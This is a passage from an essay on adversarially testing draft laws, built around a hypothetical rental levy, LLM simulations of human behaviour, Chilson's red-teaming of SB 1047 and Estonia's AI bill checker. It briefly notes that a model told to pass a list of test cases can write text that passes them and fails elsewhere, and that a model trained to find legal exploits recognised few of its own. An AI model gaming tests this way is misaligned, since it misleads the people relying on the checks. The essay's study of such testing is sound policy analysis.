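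The town began with no laws, and the company cut wages and safety spending. When the legislator banned one practice, the company switched to another that was still legal and profitable. The researchers call this a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic. Once the legislator closed the more common loopholes, the workers' welfare settled at about 67.5 out of 100, compared with 58.8 in a town that never had laws.

In another version, the researchers reversed 70 per cent of the rulings and laws that favoured workers. Workers then filed about half as many lawsuits, and the company filed about five times as many. When suing cost workers $200 and counted as absence from work, their average welfare fell from 74.7 to 69.6. A draft can therefore fail because nobody can afford to enforce it, and searching its wording would not reveal this problem.

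These results are suggestive at best. The researchers ran each version six times. If the spreads they report are between runs, the nine-point benefit of having laws is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. The instructions also contributed to the results by giving the company a profit motive and telling workers they could break the law if the reward seemed worth the risk. Still, one episode looks realistic. The company sometimes paid $29.50 an hour when the legal minimum was $30, and raised the wage after workers sued.

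### Simulated crime rates

The larger experiment tested whether simulated people resemble real ones. The researchers simulated 10,000 people for each of four unnamed countries, using national statistics on age, income, education and drug use. A model then chose what each person would do in a scene, such as one in which the person wants a designer bag but can't afford it. The table compares the choices with recorded crime per 10,000 people.

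| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, recorded | 135 | 157 | 1 | 4 |
| Theft, Qwen 2.5 | 116 | 179 | 3 | 28 |
| Theft, Llama 3.3 | 103 | 159 | 10 | 241 |
| Assault, recorded | 26 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Assault, Qwen 2.5 | 25 | 22 | 1 | 217 |
| Assault, Llama 3.3 | 1,199 | 713 | 3,624 | 4,100 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that simulated crime rates largely reflect real ones. Qwen's figures for the first three countries are close to the real rates, but in Llama's simulation, 41 per cent of people in country D hit a stranger with a bottle. The researchers attribute the high figures for developing countries to unreported crime, which can't explain a gap that large.

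Even the close matches are hard to interpret, because the recorded figures count crimes across a whole population, while the simulated ones count how many people give in to a single temptation the researchers invented. There is no reason for the two to be equal, and a more tempting scene could have produced quite different numbers.

The details are also less lifelike than the totals. In Qwen's version of country A, about 4 per cent of drug users stole the bag, but none of the roughly 7,500 people who didn't use drugs did. When the researchers told the simulated people in country A to expect one or two years in prison, crime fell to zero. If simulated landlords responded to penalties like that, a council would conclude that any law with a stiff enough fine has no enforcement problem.

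### When simulated people can inform a law

Other studies also find that models simulate plausible totals but unrealistic individuals. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites research in which models' survey answers matched broad averages but varied too little and shifted with the wording of the prompt. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, adds that models' choices show less aversion to losses than people's and give less weight to future rewards. Assigning a model a persona may also have little effect on its answers.

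Too little variation in a simulation is a serious fault when testing a draft law, because a loophole usually starts with somebody unusual, such as the one landlord in a thousand whose lawyer thinks of the 30-day contract. A simulation full of typical landlords would leave her out and make the levy appear to work. SocioHack-style training is better at finding what she might do, but it doesn't show how many landlords would copy her. A council would need to know both to decide whether the loophole is worth closing.

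Checking a simulation against reality is difficult too. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most such work has not calibrated its models against observed behaviour. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points to a problem that more data would not solve. A city that adopts the levy never observes what would have happened without it, so it can't check half of the simulation's comparison.

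Luo and colleagues propose an institutional remedy with three preconditions for using simulations in policy. First, officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding, because the historical data behind it may reflect past discrimination. Second, the people being simulated should help design and check the simulation. Third, the public record should name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it; the validation should be independent, and affected people should have a way to contest the result.

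The second precondition would improve accuracy as well as fairness. A family that rents out its home each August could tell the modellers that it would never take a long-term tenant, whatever the levy. But the third may matter most for a legislature. Luo and colleagues warn that an imperfect result can become an established baseline once it enters the record, and legislators who can't question a model's assumptions may defer to it.

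Researchers who are more hopeful about simulations still give them a limited role. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as a source of hypotheses and a way to try out an intervention before a field experiment. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes using simulations to support decision-makers in early planning, not to replace them.

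A council could test a simulation by publishing its forecast, including the expected number of 30-day contracts, before the levy takes effect. A year later, it could compare the forecast with the contracts landlords had signed, and with those in a similar city that had no levy. One comparison wouldn't validate the method, but several would show a drafter which kinds of behaviour the simulation tends to miss.

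## Adversarial testing before adoption: procedure and objections

A landlord who stands to save thousands of dollars will probably search the levy for flaws harder than the council that wrote it did. Adversarial testing means searching the draft as that landlord would, while the council can still change it. Reading tests, formal checks, searches and simulations can all help, but each produces only a list of things that might happen. The council also needs a way to decide which of these are failures and what to do about them.

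### Running the example levy through a test

Before anyone starts drafting, the council writes down the levy's purpose, which is to return tourist flats to long-term housing, and lists some cases with the result it wants in each. The levy should apply to a week's let to a tourist, but not when a family lets its own home for two weeks each August. It also shouldn't apply when a visiting engineer rents a flat for 31 nights, even if she leaves after 20 because her project ends.

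A drafter then writes the sentence, and somebody else looks for loopholes in it. The drafter is badly placed to do this because she knows what she meant by "period" and will tend to read it that way. AI models have a similar weakness, since the one trained on SocioHack recognised only 37 per cent of its own exploits. The tester could be a tax adviser or a model from a different developer. The council gives the tester the text and some facts about the city's rental market, and asks for arrangements that leave a landlord with more money. It should pay for each distinct mechanism, because if it pays for every exploit, it will get 20 versions of the 30-day contract.

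Different people should judge the results. A tax lawyer can tell whether an arrangement complies with the text on a fair reading, and a letting agent knows better whether landlords would bother with it. The council's members have to decide whether it defeats the text's purpose.

Suppose the 30-day contract and the inflated cleaning charge both survive this review. A patch should remove what makes an exploit profitable, so the second draft counts the nights a guest stays instead of the length of the contract, and taxes the whole price: "A person who lets a dwelling to a guest who stays fewer than 30 nights shall pay a levy of 10 per cent of everything the guest pays for the stay. No levy is due on the first 28 nights in a year for which a person lets their own home."

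| Case | Wanted levy | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week in a tourist flat for $700 | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| The same week under a 30-day contract | $70 | $0 if "period" means the contract | $70 |
| A $1,000 week billed as $200 rent and $800 cleaning | $100 | $20 if a court accepts the bill | $100 |
| A family's own home for two weeks, for $1,400 | $0 | $140 | $0 |
| An engineer who stays 31 nights | $0 | $0 | $0 |
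| An engineer who signs for 31 nights, leaves after 20 and pays $2,000 | $0 | $0 if "period" means the contract | $200 |

The second draft gets the last case wrong. The council could accept this error or exempt guests who leave early for reasons beyond their control, but the exemption would give tourists a reason to invent a cancelled project.

Each later amendment requires rerunning the whole list. Suppose a committee wants to be fair to landlords with high cleaning bills and adds that cleaning charges don't count towards the price. The levy on the $1,000 week falls back to $20, and anyone who reruns the list will notice within minutes. The lead sponsor of Estonia's gambling tax bill told ERR News that the second reading brought back a corrected error. If so, testing only the November correction would have found nothing wrong.

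The tester also has to search again, because the list covers only known tricks. A holiday club could get round the second draft by renting a flat for the whole year and giving each member a week there. Members pay an annual fee and nothing for the stay itself, so the club can argue that the price on which it owes 10 per cent is zero.

No search can prove that a draft has no loopholes left, but two teams working separately can estimate how many they have missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. If one team finds $a$ mechanisms, the other finds $b$, and $c$ of them are on both lists, the estimated total is

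$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}.$$

If one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Teams that use the same model will find too many of the same flaws and so underestimate how many they have missed.

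### Why the purpose is the hardest part

Suppose the tester reports that a landlord can avoid the levy by selling his flat to a family. Councillors who want more housing will approve, while those who want revenue will object. If another landlord raises his prices, pays the levy and keeps letting to tourists, the first group will object and the second will approve. Both groups are looking at the same text and the same behaviour, so they need a written statement of the levy's purpose to settle which result is a failure, and more testing can't supply one.

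Legislators may be reluctant to write a purpose clause, since vague wording wins votes and the clause can affect how courts read the rest of a law. A separate test document avoids some of this, though a court might still consult it. Listing cases also makes agreement easier. Councillors who want housing and councillors who want revenue can both accept that the 30-day contract should pay, even if they would never agree on why. If they can't agree about the family in August, they have found a policy dispute that the drafter would otherwise have settled for them.

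A short list of cases is a stand-in for the purpose, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. A drafter, or a model told to pass the test, can write a text that produces the right result in the six listed cases and the wrong result elsewhere. The council could keep some cases secret until the draft is finished, as AI researchers keep test questions out of a model's training data.

Who fills in the wanted results also matters. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, separates a legislature's "epistemic functions", such as gathering and analysing knowledge, from legislative judgment, which he links to democratic authority. Searching for exploits belongs with the epistemic functions, but deciding that the family in August should pay nothing is a judgment. A model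 can suggest cases the council hadn't considered, but if it also supplies the wanted results, the test can show only that the text produces the results the model chose.

The European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, takes a similar position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that while the parliament was preparing new rules on AI, she told members not to rely on it when drafting laws. An adversarial test is compatible with that warning as long as members debate the law's purpose themselves.

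### The red-teaming of California's SB 1047

Engineers "red-team" a system by attacking it on purpose to find its faults. Neil Chilson's *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024) applied the idea to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". Chilson is a computer scientist and lawyer who held a senior post at the FTC, the American consumer protection and competition agency. He had criticised the bill from the start, and he invited volunteers to write to him at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies.

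Chilson played two characters, one of them an ambitious prosecutor in 2030. In this scenario, a security company has checked a software update with a small contractor's tool, which relies on a big developer's AI model. The update stops millions of Californian computers from starting and does $400 million of damage. That is below the bill's $500 million threshold, but the bill also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". The prosecutor therefore pursues the model's developer, which has the most money, and presents the damage itself as evidence that the developer was careless.

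His other character is an official who wants to stop AI development altogether. The bill required developers to submit a copy of their safety protocol. The official starts investigating a protocol as soon as it arrives, and asks a court to halt the developer's work until the investigation ends.

Both characters enforce the law too aggressively rather than trying to evade it. Chilson mentions an auditor who follows the letter of the law while keeping a client happy, which is closer to exploiting a loophole, but he doesn't develop the example. A tester who supported the bill might have begun with a company that kept its models just below the bill's size threshold.

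Chilson's stake doesn't make his scenarios wrong. "Comparable severity" is vague, and legislators could have decided whether $400 million was enough. But his views affect what he counts as a failure. He expected the bill to delay the most advanced models by three to six months and treated this as a drawback, though he acknowledged that people who want slower AI development might see it as a benefit. A legislature could recruit testers from both camps and judge their findings against the same written purpose.

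Chilson's best evidence that such criticism helps is how the bill changed. Its sponsors dropped criminal penalties and a clause that could have covered much smaller models, although, by his account, supporters had called many of the critics' worries fanciful. It is hard to tell whether the critics persuaded the sponsors or just had enough political weight. Nobody could check Chilson's forecasts because the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

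### Estonia's checks and the guidelines for parliaments

Estonia seems to have come closest to routine testing. Kristen Michal, the prime minister, told Stokel-Walker that the AI checks he had urged parliament to use "could be a smart and practical solution". *From Slip-Up to Solution* reports that officials told Luukas Ilves they had used his AI checker, Apsakaleidja, to correct new mistakes in bills they were working on. Ilves has considered having it email a committee's chair whenever it finds a serious problem. AInauten's *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia's AI 'Fuckup Finder'* says Estonia now uses AI to spot legal errors before they become law.

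Apsakaleidja overlaps with an adversarial test because it looks for unintended consequences as well as inconsistencies. But its first version used a fairly simple prompt, with no list of intended results and nobody looking for ways to profit from the text. The Estonian parliament's own pilot project is less like such a test. It uses OpenAI's models to search parliamentary documents and the official gazette, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Estonian parliament trains MPs and staff in using AI tools*.

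Estonia's government has also proposed changing its drafting rules. According to Andres Lehtmets, the change would take effect in May 2026 and require officials to assess whether AI or automation could be part of the solution each time they prepare a law. That assessment comes before a draft exists, so it can't test one, but a government could use the same kind of rule to require an adversarial test.

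Elsewhere, parliaments have adopted AI faster than they have made rules for it. In *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) reports that 29 per cent of 115 parliaments and chambers surveyed in 2024 used AI, but only 3 per cent used it to draft bills and manage amendments. Rey (2026) reports in *From Shadow to Institutional AI* that preliminary figures for 2026 put the share using AI at 88 per cent.

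In 2024, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, published 40 guidelines for AI in parliaments, covering ethics, human autonomy, privacy and security, oversight, system design and training. The guidelines are about using AI safely rather than testing bills for loopholes, but their requirements for transparency and oversight would also apply to any AI system that a parliament used to test bills.

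### The argument for compulsory tests

Some scholars already think parliaments have a duty to use AI on drafts. Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor, whose article Bar-Siman-Tov summarises, call it "a constitutional imperative" because it can reduce ambiguities and inconsistencies that human drafters struggle to avoid. A duty to run adversarial tests needs a longer argument, with roughly these premises:

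1. Testers can find many flaws before a law takes effect.
2. Finding them early helps the public.
3. Legislators want to close the loopholes that testers find.
4. The resulting patches improve the law.
5. Testers can keep up with amendments.

Programs have rediscovered enough known schemes to make it likely that testers can find some flaws in advance. But they also raise many false alarms, as o3 did when it accepted a third of the deliberately broken tax schemes. Experts have to sort through these, and drafting offices are short of experts. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what is at stake. If a review costs €50,000, it pays for itself once it has a 1.25 per cent chance of preventing a loss like Estonia's €4 million. A bill that renames a bridge would not justify that expense, so a sensible duty to test would cover only bills that move a lot of money or impose serious penalties.

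The objection to early discovery is that a list of working exploits also helps people who want to use them. The search programs carry the same risk, since a tax adviser can run one as easily as a council can. But good advisers will search a published bill even if the council withholds its exploits. Publishing them before the vote also does less harm than publishing them afterwards, because nobody can exploit a law that isn't in force and the council can still repair it.

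Findings remain dangerous when they reveal flaws that the council decides to leave, or flaws in older laws that the testers discover along the way. In software, people who find a security flaw often tell the maker privately and publish only after the repair. This would be harder for a legislature, which may need years to amend an old act, and many people who could benefit from the flaw might learn of it in that time. Discovering a flaw late also does harm. Some Estonian gambling companies were willing to keep paying after the error, but the finance ministry said it couldn't legally treat the money as tax, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*.

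The weakest premise is that legislators want to fix the flaws that testing finds. Ireland knowingly kept the Double Irish tax loophole open for years, and legislators may accept a loophole to win a colleague's vote. A bill's stated purpose can also hide its real one. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data collected from school pupils. The bill appealed to people who cared about privacy, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. If a tester had reported that the bill would exclude useful software, its backers would not have wanted to fix it.

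Adversarial testing can be justified even if a loophole's supporters don't want to close it, because other legislators and the public have a good claim to know about it before the vote. A legislature could require a public answer to every serious finding and accept "we want this exemption" as an answer. This requirement would end some bargains that survive only because nobody mentions them, and a few of those may be worth having. It would also tempt a majority to state a bill's purpose so vaguely that no loophole could be shown to defeat it.

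Patches don't always improve a law either. They make it longer and can conflict with other provisions or affect honest people, such as the landlord whose engineer leaves early. But the council can test a patch on the same list of cases as the original draft, and reject it if it closes one exploit but spoils two ordinary lets. Sometimes deleting a provision works better. If landlords kept passing off tourist flats as their own homes, the council could drop the exemption for landlords' own homes and lower the rate, instead of adding a page to define "home".

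Last-minute amendments are a problem mainly because they leave little time for testing. A program can rerun a list of cases in minutes, but a new search and an expert review could take days. Opponents might also use the tests to delay a bill. The Italian Senate once faced millions of obstructive amendments to a single bill, as Bar-Siman-Tov recounts, and language models make such amendments easier to write. A legislature could avoid this by testing only the amendments it adopts and leaving a few days between the final text and the final vote, except in emergencies. Estonian staff had more than a week to check the gambling tax bill after its second reading, which would have been ample time to rerun a list of cases.

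With these repairs, the argument supports a duty to test important bills and respond to the findings, but not a rule that a bill must pass its test, because that rule would give whoever ran the test a veto over the legislature.

### Alternatives to finding every loophole

The council could instead write the levy so that missed loopholes do less damage. The table shows what four such approaches would do about the 30-day contract.

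| Approach | Effect on the 30-day contract | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A broader standard, such as a levy on lets "mainly for tourism" | A court can ignore the contract's length | Landlords can't be sure which lets count |
| An anti-avoidance clause | The tax office can cancel the saving | Officials and landlords argue about motives |
| An expiry date after three years | The contract avoids the levy until then | Good provisions expire too, unless the council renews them |
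| A power for officials to amend the levy | Officials can close the loophole within weeks or months | Elected members lose some control over a tax |

All four have the advantage that nobody has to foresee the contract, but each has weaknesses. A standard or an anti-avoidance clause works best against artificial arrangements and may do nothing about a guest who really stays for a free thirtieth night. An expiry date can limit a loss, as it did when the first black liquor credit ended in 2009, but it doesn't help the council write a better replacement. Officials with a power to amend can respond to both loopholes and perverse incentives, but they can also make new mistakes quickly, and in Britain Parliament hardly ever rejects what they write. Some constitutions limit this option for taxes; Estonia's requires a statute.

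For the levy, a test combined with an anti-avoidance clause looks better than either alone. With the test, the council could give clear answers for common kinds of let, so the clause would leave landlords uncertain only in unusual cases. If the council also allowed officials to amend the levy, it should require them to rerun the list of cases before each change.

### The race between exploitation and amendment

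However good the test, landlords will keep looking after the levy takes effect. Suppose they need $f$ months on average to find a loophole in each new version, and the council needs $a$ months to close it. If the two sides take turns, the levy has an open loophole for this share of the time:

$$\frac{a}{a+f}$$

If each side needs 24 months, the share is 50 per cent. If AI cuts the landlords' time to three months and the council still needs 24, the share rises to 89 per cent. The council can bring it back to 50 per cent by also amending the levy within three months. Testing before adoption helps by increasing $f$, because landlords then have to find something that the testers missed.

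One essay draws on SocioHack to recommend faster redrafting and specialised bodies for disputes. It argues that if legal systems barely change, the people they regulate will speed up first, because private companies can adopt new models without a public body's procedures and caution. Legislatures work in the open, while companies change their behaviour in private and know more about their own business than any regulator. A bill drafted with the best model of 2027 may face better models within three months. Much existing law also works only because most people can't afford a lawyer to find a way around it, and AI could change that. If the regulated product is itself an AI system with legal skills, one loophole may help its owner find the next.

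American export controls show how such a race can go. In 2022 the government restricted sales to China of chips that exchange data above a certain speed. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and the government tightened the rules in 2023. Nvidia then designed another chip, and in 2025 the government required a licence to sell it. The government took a year or more to issue each new rule.

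The essay is still optimistic, mainly because the state sets the terms of the contest. It can decide who hears disputes over a rule and what a company must prove to win. It can also forbid an activity without a licence, which leaves less room for workarounds, and monitor what licence holders do. Some governments can spend far more on legal analysis than most companies, or reserve the strongest models for their own use. A government also chooses when to publish a rule, so it can spend months attacking its own draft first. AI might also make broad standards more predictable, if a program could forecast how judges would apply them.

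These advantages help only legislatures that use them, and the author considers special protection realistic for a few high-stakes rules but not for the legal system as a whole. Months of private testing would also be difficult for a legislature that has to debate its bills in public. A city council is unlikely to get exclusive use of a leading model or a special court for its housing levy, but before voting it can run the same models that its landlords can buy.
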